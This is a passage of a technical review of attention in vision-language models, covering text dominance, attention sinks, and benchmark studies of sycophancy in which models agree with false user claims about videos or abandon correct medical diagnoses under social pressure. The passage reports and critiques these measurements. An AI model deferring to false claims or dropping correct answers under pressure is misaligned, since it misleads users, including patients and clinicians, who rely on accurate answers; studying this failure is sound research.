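Another proposed cause is that the model's queries match text better than images. The token that predicts an answer is a text token, and the language model learned to compute queries mainly from text before developers connected it to a vision encoder. *Look on Demand* tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B with 232 school science questions. When the model produced the first token of its answer, the average attention score before the softmax was about 2.5 times higher for text tokens than for image tokens.

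Unlike a weight, a score before the softmax can be any number, including a negative one. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the ratio of two weights depends on the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{a_{\text{text}}}{a_{\text{image}}}=e^{\,s_{\text{text}}-s_{\text{image}}}.$$

Scores of 2.5 and 1 give the text token 4.5 times the weight of the image token. Scores of 5 and 2 have the same ratio, but give the text token 20 times the weight. Adding 10 to every score would change their ratio but not the weights. The 2.5 figure therefore supports the idea that text scores higher, but doesn't show how much more attention text receives. It is also somewhat unclear what the figure measures, because the appendix to *Look on Demand* describes averaging attention weights in the same analysis.

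In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared image keys with text keys using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. In the first layer of three models, image keys and text keys were 0.57 to 0.95 apart, while two subsets of the same kind of key were at most 0.09 apart.

This shows that the two kinds of key differ, but a query could match either kind. The distance between them also tends to shrink with depth, while text dominance tends to grow. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one test set, the distance fell from 0.93 in an early layer to 0.06 in a middle layer and 0.04 in a late one. The distance alone therefore can't explain why text dominance increases in later layers.

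Zheng and colleagues then trained models to bring the keys closer together. Attention from text to image tokens rose in most layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Answers improved only slightly when the prompt contained irrelevant text. On questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.8%, compared with 71.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also gives image and text tokens their own trainable parameters, which could account for some of its gains. On a mathematics test, the full method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 1.84 points, and aligning the keys alone raised it by 1.67. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the full method added 2.65 points, but aligning the keys alone added only 0.06.

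*Process then Retrieve* (2026) replaced image tokens with the text tokens closest to them in meaning. Attention to those positions rose substantially though their number stayed the same, so something other than token count must affect attention. The paper's explanation is that image tokens arrive with much of their meaning already worked out and need less processing in later layers. If so, low attention to them could be harmless. But the result would also fit the explanation based on attention keys, because text keys should match text-trained queries better than image keys do.

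### When models follow the text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether a model's answers follow the image or the text, which attention weights don't show. They gave ten models 5,500 questions about images, each with accurate, false or irrelevant text, and looked at the questions where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. The text preference ratio is the percentage of these questions where the model gave its text-only answer when it had both sources, leaving out questions where its answer matched neither.

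They describe the models as having "blind faith in text", but the models varied widely. With false text about photographs, the ratio was 9.6% for Claude Sonnet, 27.1% for GPT-4o, 29.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The prompts warned that the text might be wrong.

Text that seems relevant has more influence. When Deng and colleagues added passages unrelated to the image, models followed the passages more often if the wording resembled the question. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that relevant text can also help. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, they asked five models to fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example, the image shows women playing soccer on a beach, but the caption's wording suggests volleyball.

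Fang and colleagues measured how strongly the wording favoured the model's text-only guess over the correct word, using

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\text{guess})}{P(\text{guess})+P(\text{correct word})}.$$

They also recorded coverage, the fraction of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentioned. Over 2,839 captions, a stronger preference for the text-only guess was associated with more errors in all five models, and higher coverage with fewer errors in four. Models made some errors even when they had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant parts of the image, and in cases where they had done so, accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when $p_{\text{ling}}$ was at least 0.99 than when it was lower.

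The order of the prompt also matters, at least in Phi-3.5, the only model in which Deng and colleagues tested it. Phi-3.5 followed the added text more when the text came before the image, whether that text was accurate, false or irrelevant. Abhinandan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B attends more to an image that comes last. If Phi-3.5 does too, putting the text first would make it attend more to the image and also follow the text more. Neither group measured both attention to the image and reliance on the text in the same model.

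Larger models tend to resist false text better. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text preference ratio for false text about photographs fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. On scanned documents it fell only from 87.8% to 82.7%. Fang and colleagues also report that larger models more often override misleading wording. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found the same general trend within model families.

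Deng and colleagues suggest that models follow text because they train on far more text than image data. With $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples that include images, they derive an upper limit on the expected error for each kind of data. The limit for image data contains the term $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ reflects the mismatch between the two kinds of data. The corresponding term for text is $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon$, which is much smaller when $N$ is much larger than $M$. The actual errors may be smaller than these limits, and the limits don't show that a model will prefer text when text and image conflict.

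Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that training matters. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, including some with false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%. The training didn't reduce the number of image tokens, so having many redundant image tokens isn't enough to make a model follow the text.

### Whether text dominance goes with deference

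Nobody seems to have tested whether models with stronger text dominance on neutral prompts also defer more to false claims, and the published figures support different answers depending on the measure. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed false text far more often than Qwen2-VL-7B. Wu and colleagues studied related versions of these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Total attention to text was higher in LLaVA, which fits a link between dominance and deference, but the MDI was higher in Qwen, which contradicts one. Results across model sizes also fit poorly with such a link, since the MDI in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL rises from 21 to 92 as the model grows, while larger models generally resist false text better.

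*SnapBench* (2026) provides the closest comparison across models. It tested models that search for matching items using an image and text. Models whose attention to the image fell more when text was present also tended to lose more accuracy when the text was corrupted. The correlation was 0.63, but it could easily be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.26, which corresponds to only five models. None of the models was answering a question about a false claim.

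Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, offer indirect evidence from retraining. They measured how much better a model predicted each training answer with the real image than with a blurred one, then trained only on the examples and words that benefited most. They report that the retrained models based their answers more on the image and less on language habits. Sethuraman and colleagues report that instruction tuning weakened a video model's visual grounding, and that the model also became more likely to accept false claims. Training changes much more than a model's attention, so neither result shows that text dominance causes deference.

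## Attention sinks: image tokens that draw attention whatever the question

In many models, a handful of image tokens receive a large part of the image attention share on every question but contribute almost nothing to the answer. The share counts these tokens the same as any others, so if a false claim shifts attention away from only these tokens, the share falls even though the model uses the picture as much as before.

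### Why softmax produces sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives the usual explanation for sinks: when no available token matches a query, the attention weight still has to go somewhere, and it collects on tokens that carry little information.

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, all with a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head outputs the average of their values whether or not that is useful. If we add a sink with a score of 5 and a value close to zero, it takes 0.94 of the attention, and the ten tokens' combined contribution shrinks to about a sixteenth of what it was. If one of the ten then matches the query with a score of 7, that token gets 0.87 of the attention and the sink's share drops to 0.12. The sink therefore suppresses the head's output unless a token matches the query strongly.

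Su and colleagues note that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. *Let ViT Speak* attributes this to one-way attention. Every later token can attend to the first one, which makes it a convenient place for surplus attention weight. In a vision encoder, all patches can attend to one another, so no position has that advantage, and sinks tend to form in patches with little content.

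### How Kang and colleagues found visual sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive high attention from unrelated words. For one picture, "knife" and "cup" both gave high weight to the same irrelevant patches. Since the location didn't depend on the word, the researchers looked for a property of the image tokens themselves that would explain the attention.

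Each token's vector in this model has 4,096 entries. In the irrelevant image tokens, entries 1415 and 2533 are extremely large, as they also are in the start-of-sequence token, the best-known text sink. To measure this, the researchers divided the larger of the two entries by the typical size of an entry in the same vector:

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{k=1}^{4096}x_k^2}}.$$

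A token counts as a sink in a given layer if $\phi$ is at least 20 in the vector entering that layer. If all entries were equally large, $\phi$ would be 1. When $\phi$ is 20, one entry accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. The entries that matter depend on the underlying language model, so they differ in other models.

Most of the visual sinks lay in the image background. When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them, performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test by deleting the sinks from the input. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score stayed at 52.7, and the attention the sinks had received moved to text sinks in the system prompt.

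Attention can concentrate on a few image tokens even when the image shows nothing. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, gave the model InstructBLIP a black canvas and asked for a description. They measured relevancy, which combines all layers to estimate each token's influence on the output. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the total relevancy. The pattern was similar for other meaningless images and other questions. Relevancy is not raw attention, and Fazli and colleagues did not check whether these tokens meet Kang and colleagues' rule. Still, a researcher who saw such a concentration on a real photograph could easily mistake it for a response to part of the scene.

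Kang and colleagues proposed moving attention weight from sinks to other image tokens. Their method selects heads that give at least 0.2 of their attention to the image and most of that to non-sink tokens. The required fraction varies from 0.5 to 0.9 with the type of task. In those heads, it takes 60% of the weight on all sinks, including text sinks, and distributes it over the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. For example, if a head gives 0.40 to text sinks, 0.05 to visual sinks and 0.25 to other image tokens, the method moves 0.27 to those other tokens, raising their total to 0.52.

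The gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B were mostly small. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 78.6% on one general set of visual questions, from 50.0% to 53.7% on another, and from 84.8% to 85.9% on a test of whether named objects are present. When the researchers redistributed weight in every head, the model produced no usable answers and scored zero. Many heads evidently need their sinks, as one would expect if a sink lets a head add little to the model's output.

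### Visual sinks in ten models

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026), Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured visual sinks in ten open models. They used V*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, with a box marking the object each question is about. For each image token, they averaged the attention it received from the question's tokens and divided that by the total for the image. They counted a token as a sink if it lay outside the box and its share was at least 100 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly across the image.

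The table gives the sinks' share of in-image attention in the layer where it was highest, leaving out the first quarter of the layers.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Share of in-image attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% |
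| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues count the seven models above 15% as having visual sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of roughly 3,300 image tokens received two thirds of the attention on the image. When the researchers replaced the question with a generic prompt, the sinks in the later layers hardly changed. Of the tokens that were sinks under either prompt, 73% to 92% were sinks under both.

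These are peak figures, and other layers of the same model can differ greatly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token never lay on the target object at layer 30 of 36, where the sinks were strongest. At the model's best layer, it lay on the object in 80% of the images. *SAGE* (2026) likewise reports that early and late layers concentrate on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. This complicates Li and colleagues' proposal that sycophancy comes from insufficient attention to the image in later layers, because sinks may distort the image's measured share of attention most in those layers.

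### Why the sinks come from the language model

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but the first uses Qwen2.5 as its language model and the second uses Qwen3. Sinks receive 2% of in-image attention in one and 24% in the other. The two versions may also differ in training, so this comparison alone can't show that the language model causes the difference.

The tokens' keys provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that a visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key once the average image key is subtracted from both. This similarity separated sinks from other image tokens with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven models with sinks. The length of a token's vector also identified sinks well in the Qwen3 models and Pixtral but failed on Gemma-4, so a token can become a sink without the extreme values that Kang and colleagues found.

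The researchers then changed the keys in one layer of four models, using 20 images. Removing the text sink's direction from the visual sinks' keys reduced the attention those sinks received to zero, though in Pixtral the researchers had to shift the keys to a typical image value instead. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. When they gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention, up from almost none. Because the text sink's key belongs to the language model, these results explain why the choice of language model matters so much.

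### Moving the attention back to the text sink

To remove the sinks throughout a model, Zhang and colleagues edit the key of every image token that points towards the text sink's key. If $u$ is the text sink's direction, with length 1, the edit is

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\Big(k_j\cdot u-\operatorname{median}_{i\in I}(k_i\cdot u)\Big)u .$$

The edit sets the key's component along the sink direction to a typical level and leaves the rest of the key unchanged. It doesn't change the token's value vector, so the token's content remains available to any head whose query matches the key.

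The table shows the effect on V* in the four models that have visual sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt.

| Model | Question's attention on the text sink | Accuracy | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

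The attention that the visual sinks lost went to the text sink, and attention to the target object stayed about the same. Accuracy changed by at most three points. The visual sinks had received 29% to 77% of in-image attention in their strongest layer but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the heads' output, because their value vectors are very short.

Zhang and colleagues also tried spreading the sinks' attention over the rest of the image, following Kang and colleagues. In Qwen3-VL-8B this raised attention to the target object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat, as it did in InternVL3.5-8B. Giving the right object more attention therefore need not improve the answer. The gains Kang and colleagues reported may still hold, since the two studies used different models, questions and rules for selecting heads.

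The edit did more harm in Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the models with few sinks, where accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. The edit had turned ordinary tokens into new sinks in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited raised accuracy to 65%, about the same as the 66% that the unedited model scored in a second run.

### High-attention tokens that may carry content

Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and at normal image size the text sink is too far back for the question tokens to attend to, so image tokens act as the sink instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt came within range, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Shrinking the image also removes detail, so the drop may not be due only to the text sink coming within range.

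Gemma-4's visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the output of the heads in these layers. The key edit changed between 4% and 22% of answers, depending on model size. Discarding these tokens as empty would therefore remove something the model uses.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sinks that form in the language model from encoder sinks, which are three to five tokens per image that already have unusually long vectors when they leave the vision encoder. An average encoder sink receives 1.13% of the output tokens' attention, compared with 1.27% for a language-model sink and 0.15% for other image tokens. Kang and colleagues' rule isn't designed to find encoder sinks, because their extreme values are in different vector entries (982, 2494 and 3263) from those of language-model sinks.

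Luo and colleagues think that these encoder sinks summarise the scene. When they translated image tokens into words, the encoder sinks from 300 pictures of cats were strongly associated with "cat", while other tokens produced far fewer related words. The encoder sinks alone worked well for questions about simple scenes as a whole, and removing them helped with questions about local detail.

Fan and colleagues disagree. They found that encoder sinks were almost identical across 1,000 images and received little attention from the language model. Deleting them barely changed the average score, from 52.7 to 52.8, but this doesn't rule out useful content, since the remaining tokens could supply the same information. The two groups' attention figures also conflict, which may be partly because Luo and colleagues set a higher threshold for vector length (100 against 75) and so measured some different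 tokens.

### What a fall in the image share can mean

Suppose the last token gives 0.30 of its attention to the image, and 66% of this goes to sinks, as in Qwen3-VL-8B's peak layer. The other image tokens receive 0.102. Suppose a false claim then lowers the image share to 0.24. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Image share | On visual sinks | On other image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
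| Before the claim | 0.300 | 0.198 | 0.102 |
| After, all of the loss from sinks | 0.240 | 0.138 | 0.102 |
| After, loss in proportion | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.082 |
| After, all of the loss from other image tokens | 0.240 | 0.198 | 0.042 |

Suppose the image share of attention falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Attention to the content of the picture stays at about 0.10 if the sinks lose all of that 0.06, but drops by 59% if the other image tokens lose it. The image share doesn't distinguish between these cases. It can also stay at 0.30 while attention to the content falls, as it would if the sinks gained 0.05 and the other image tokens lost 0.05.

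Researchers therefore have to report attention on sinks and on other image tokens separately, layer by layer, with and without the misleading claim, before they treat a fall in the image tokens' share of attention as reduced use of the image. They should also report attention on the text sink, since attention can move between visual and text sinks with little effect on the answer. Measures that exclude tokens before the image usually leave out the text sink but still count the visual ones.

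The rule for choosing sinks can also affect the comparison. A claim placed after the image does not change the image tokens' vectors or keys, so a rule based on either will select the same sinks in both prompts. A rule based on attention received could reclassify a token because of the claim. The study would then need to show that removing the chosen sinks does not change the answers of the model being studied, a test Gemma-4 would fail. If attention to the remaining image tokens fell more with the claim than with filler of the same length, less information would probably be reaching the last token directly from the image.

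### System tokens and the tendency to answer yes

The largest sinks are usually in the text before the image. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, report that the tokens before the image, which they call system tokens, often receive more than 70% of all attention. They argue that much of this attention is redundant and leaves too little for the image and the user's text. On their account, the model then relies on a coarse representation of its input and defaults to answering yes.

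To test this, they removed all attention to system tokens in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and divided it between the image and the user's text in proportion to the attention each already had. If those layers gave 0.70 to system tokens, 0.10 to the image and 0.20 to the user's text, the new shares would be 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The test questions came in pairs that differed slightly in image or wording, so that the answer was yes to one and no to the other.

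| Test set | Correct share of yes | Yes answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% |
| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% |

Moving the attention seems to make the model answer "no" more often in general. This helps where the model says "yes" too often and hurts on MME, where it already says "yes" too rarely. On NaturalBench questions with options A and B instead of yes and no, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

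It is also unclear whether system tokens were taking attention that the rest of the input needed. When Chan and colleagues removed the attention to system tokens without moving it elsewhere, HallusionBench accuracy barely changed, at 45.7%. This fits the idea that sinks contribute little, but it also means that the improvement came from amplifying attention to the other tokens, more than threefold in the example above. Attending to system tokens may be how some of the affected heads stay inactive, in which case the intervention activated them.

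Moving system attention only to the user's text raised accuracy on HallusionBench to 58.0%, compared with 51.5% when it went only to the image. This suggests that a lack of attention to the image was not the main problem. Chan and colleagues didn't test false claims, where extra attention to the user's words could easily do harm. The results also vary across models. Moving system attention to both image and text gave no consistent gains in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and in Qwen2-VL-7B it never helped by more than 0.5%.

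In a study of deference, this tendency to say yes could pass for agreement with the user's claim.

### Whether false claims create the sink pattern

In *Don't Deceive Me*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that a false statement from the user makes the model attend to irrelevant parts of the image, and that sinks make the model easier to mislead. Their method, GasEraser, reduces the weight on text sinks by 40% in selected heads of the first 16 layers and gives the freed weight to image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Before this transfer, it sets the weight on visual sinks to zero. It identifies sinks by their extreme entries, as Kang and colleagues do.

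The test used GaslightingBench, which has 1,287 multiple-choice questions about images. After the model answers, the user makes a false statement and the model has to choose again.

| Model | Accuracy before the false statement | After it | After it, with GasEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.3% | 24.7% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 65.9% | 19.8% | 35.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.9% | 33.4% | 41.5% |

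When a false statement lowers accuracy, GasEraser recovers 48% of the loss in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 19% in InternVL2-8B. Changing attention weights therefore affected whether these models kept to the right answer.

Taking weight from the text sinks alone produced nearly all of the gain. When Jiao and colleagues took it only from the visual sinks, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 24.7% to 25.9% and LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 19.8% to 14.6%. They describe their method as taking attention away from misleading text, but their rule selects text tokens by the size of certain entries, whether or not the tokens belong to the false statement. In language models, such tokens are mostly the first token, punctuation and words with little meaning. When the researchers took weight from all text tokens instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached only 37.5%.

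The experiments also don't show that false text causes the sink pattern. The direct evidence is one example attention map, in which words from a misleading statement attend to the background of an image. The experiments don't include a map for a true or neutral statement of the same length, or measure sink attention across the benchmark. Kang and colleagues saw the same kind of pattern with ordinary words, and Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same sinks after replacing the question, so the map could have looked much the same without misleading text.

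The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret, because GaslightingBench contains only false statements. The model's first answer remains in the conversation, and Jiao and colleagues didn't measure the correction rate. GasEraser may therefore make a model rely more on the image, or it may just make the model less likely to change its answer.

Changing the task had a larger effect on InternVL2-8B than GasEraser did. When the prompt asked whether the user's statement was correct or wrong, accuracy after the false statement was 70.6% without GasEraser and 71.3% with it. This small difference suggests that GasEraser adds little once the model has to judge the statement. A general tendency to answer "wrong" would raise both figures.

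## Experiments that compare neutral and misleading prompts

The most direct way to see whether misleading text moves attention is to keep the image or video fixed, change the text, and compare the attention weights. Two large studies have done roughly this, one with a user who makes false claims about a video and the other with a user who challenges a correct answer about a medical image.

### False claims about video

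REVEAL, a benchmark by Sethuraman and colleagues, includes a sycophancy test built on 186 first-person videos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote pairs of statements for each video, one accurate and one with a small false change, for a total of 2,232 pairs. The change swaps the order of two actions, replaces an action with a similar one (mincing for slicing), reverses a process (closing a drawer for opening it), or alters an attribute of an object, such as its colour. Five annotators checked 400 of the altered statements and unanimously judged 96% of them false.

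The model receives the video and a message from a user who claims to have studied the video carefully and reports the false statement as an observation. The model must answer AGREE or DISAGREE.

| Who answered | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| People (400 claims) | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% |
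| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 25.5% |

Of the eleven models, including the four Qwen2-VL models described earlier, ten scored worse than guessing. A model that couldn't make out the video and guessed evenly would score about 50%, so the lower scores suggest a bias towards answering AGREE. Gemini rejected even more of the claims (83.4%) when Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote them, so its lead doesn't come from having written the claims itself.

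Sethuraman and colleagues tested only the false statement in each pair, so we can't tell from the scores whether this tendency to agree depends on the statement being false. Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with 70% of the false statements. If it also agrees with 70% of the true ones, its answers don't depend on what the video shows. If it agrees with 98% of the true ones, it is using the video but accepts the user's claims too readily.

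### The fall in attention to the video

To look for a mechanism, the researchers measured the share of the last token's attention that fell on video tokens in three 28-layer models, first with a neutral question and then with a false claim.

| Model | Mean change in video share | Attention on video relative to the user's words, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | −0.019 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 5.6 |
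| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.052 | 3.9 |

In the base model, attention to image tokens fell slightly, by about the same amount in every layer. In the two instruction-tuned models, it barely changed in the first six layers. The drop then grew, reaching about −0.15 in the final layer, layer 27. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning roughly triples the loss of attention and concentrates it in the layers where the model forms its answer.

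They call the last column a video-to-claim ratio and interpret its decline as weaker visual grounding. But a neutral prompt contains no claim, so the ratio must compare attention to the video with attention to the words of the user's question. Those words received about 0.020 of the attention in the base model and 0.050 in the instruction-tuned ones. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives very rough video shares of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20. On these estimates, instruction tuning cut Qwen2-VL's attention to the video by about a fifth, and most of the drop in the ratio came from extra attention to the question. The 4.5-fold decline they report, from 17.7 to 3.9, also reflects a change of model generation as well as tuning.

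The same estimates suggest that the misleading prompt's extra length alone accounts for little of the fall in video attention. The neutral example has 12 words and the misleading one has 18. If each word drew as much attention as before, the share of the user's text in the tuned Qwen2-VL would rise from 0.050 to 0.075, and dilution would lower the video share from 0.280 to about 0.273. The reported fall is about seven times larger. Either the words of the claim attract more attention than the words of a question, or attention moves to something else, such as a text sink.

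The two prompts also set different tasks, which is a more serious problem. The neutral prompt asks how many people are in the video and what they are doing, which nobody can answer without looking. The misleading prompt ends with "Do you agree?", and a model that tends to say yes can do so with little use of the video. The experiment didn't include a neutral yes-or-no question ("Are three children running together?"), which would have controlled for this difference. It also didn't include a true claim in the same wording as the misleading prompt, which would have isolated the effect of falsehood.

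There are smaller doubts too. The paper's appendix describes a sample of 300 videos but reports that the fall held for "all three videos", so it isn't clear how much data lies behind the curves. All three models belong to the Qwen family. Sethuraman and colleagues cite as supporting evidence that, in later layers, the values in video tokens' vectors vary less relative to those in text tokens' vectors. They didn't compare that measure between neutral and misleading prompts, so it can't show what a false claim does.

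### Stronger wording and meaningless videos

In a further test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers varied how strongly the prompt pushed an answer. They also replaced the video with a black screen or random noise and measured how much the model's prediction of its first word changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each possible first word $w$ with the real video and $Q$ gives it with the substitute. Identical predictions have a divergence of 0. For a model that is certain of its first word when it sees the real video, a divergence of 4.27 means that this word has a probability of only 1.4% with the substitute. At 0.48 the probability is 62%, and at 0.10 it is 90%.

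| Measure | Neutral prompt | Weak suggestion | Strong suggestion | Assertive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output token's attention on video | 24.6% | 21.6% | 20.1% | 11.8% |
| Divergence, real against black | 4.27 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 0.48 |
| Divergence, real against noise | 1.98 | – | – | 0.10 |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that an assertive prompt makes the video "causally inert". The model's output supports this conclusion, because under the strongest prompt it was the same for the real video and the black one. With the neutral prompt, the model described the real video and reported that the black one showed nothing.

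However, the strongest prompt may not have been a user's assertion. Its figures are identical to those from another comparison in the same paper, where the example prompt is a multiple-choice question that lists the steps of cooking eggs in their usual order. Answers to a multiple-choice question have only a few plausible first words, so the predictions can differ less than they do in an open description. The model could also pick "serve" as the last step with the real video because it sees someone serving, and with the black video because recipes usually end that way. To show that the video had no influence, the researchers would have needed a video that contradicts the text.

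Between the weak and the strong suggestion, attention on the video fell slightly, but the video's influence, measured by blacking it out, rose slightly. These measurements seem to come from a single video, so neither change means much. The difference between a black screen and a real video is clearer. With the neutral prompt, the black screen received 5.0% of the attention, while a real video of the same duration received 24.6%, which suggests that the video's share depends on its content as well as on the text.

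If lost attention to the image caused models to defer to the user, stronger wording should also produce more deference. In *Flattery in Motion*, Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 367 videos, with prompts in which a user disputed correct answers in three tones. On average, the models abandoned 33.5% of their correct answers under strong wording, 23.9% under medium wording and 26.5% under a polite suggestion. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the attention test, the rates were 57.7%, 38.2% and 43.4%. Zhou and colleagues had picked videos on which that model was easy to mislead, which inflates its rates but doesn't obviously explain why a polite suggestion misled it more often than medium wording. The two studies used different prompts, so the mismatch is only a hint that deference doesn't consistently rise as attention to the image falls.

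### Social pressure on medical answers

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025, last revised in December 2026), Xu, Guo and colleagues studied how models respond when a user doubts a correct diagnosis. Their benchmark has 4,995 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They selected questions on which models had already changed their answers under pressure, so the failure rates are close to a worst case.

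After the model answers correctly, the user applies one of seven kinds of pressure and asks it to choose again. The user names a particular wrong option in only one kind, which the researchers call mimicry. Some of the others contain no false claim about the image. In one, the user says that the patient's family is anxious, and in another, the user warns that an error would have serious consequences.

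On average, GPT-4o abandoned 36.4% of its correct answers, the lowest share among the 16 models, and MedDR, a specialised medical model, abandoned 75.1%, the highest. All four medical models abandoned more than 64%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that specialisation can make models easier to manipulate. However, MedDR's rates under the seven kinds of pressure all lie between 74.3% and 76.1%, and a model that picked at random among four options would be wrong 75% of the time. MedDR may therefore have failed to process the second prompt at all, rather than deferred to it.

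Some of the questions are also odd. One asks how a lesion is seen on the surface of a bone and offers the name of a disease, "yes", "2" and "right" as options, and the correct answer is "right". Xu and colleagues treat a correct first answer as proof that the image contained enough evidence, but a model could sometimes answer correctly by ruling out options that make no sense.

They measured the mean attention weight on what they call social tokens. It rose from 0.045 in the first answer to 0.076 under pressure, with most of the rise in layers 10 to 25. The first value is puzzling because the prompt contained no pressure text at that point.

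| Pressure | Attention before | Attention under pressure | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior consultant recommends a change | 0.045 | 0.083 | 58.8% |
| An expert calls the answer wrong | 0.044 | 0.079 | 60.4% |
| An error would have serious consequences | 0.045 | 0.076 | 55.8% |
| The family is anxious | 0.044 | 0.075 | 57.7% |
| Other experts disagree | 0.047 | 0.065 | 58.8% |
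| A wrong option deserves another look | 0.046 | 0.060 | 54.4% |
| The image may be of poor quality | 0.046 | 0.054 | 55.7% |

Length doesn't explain the differences between the rows. Attention rose by 0.008 with the message about image quality and by 0.036 with the expert's rebuke, though the rebuke is about 15 words shorter. Across the seven rows, attention under pressure correlates with the share of abandoned answers (r = 0.64), but with so few points that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

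Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to social text that draws attention away from visual evidence. Their attention tables cover only social tokens, so the drop in attention to visual evidence is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the weights sum to 1, but the implied drop is small. If the 0.031 increase in attention to social tokens came proportionally from all other tokens, an image share of 0.30 would fall to 0.29. They also didn't compare attention between the answers that changed and those that stayed the same, which would be needed to connect the increase with the failures.

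### VIPER, a prompt that filters out pressure

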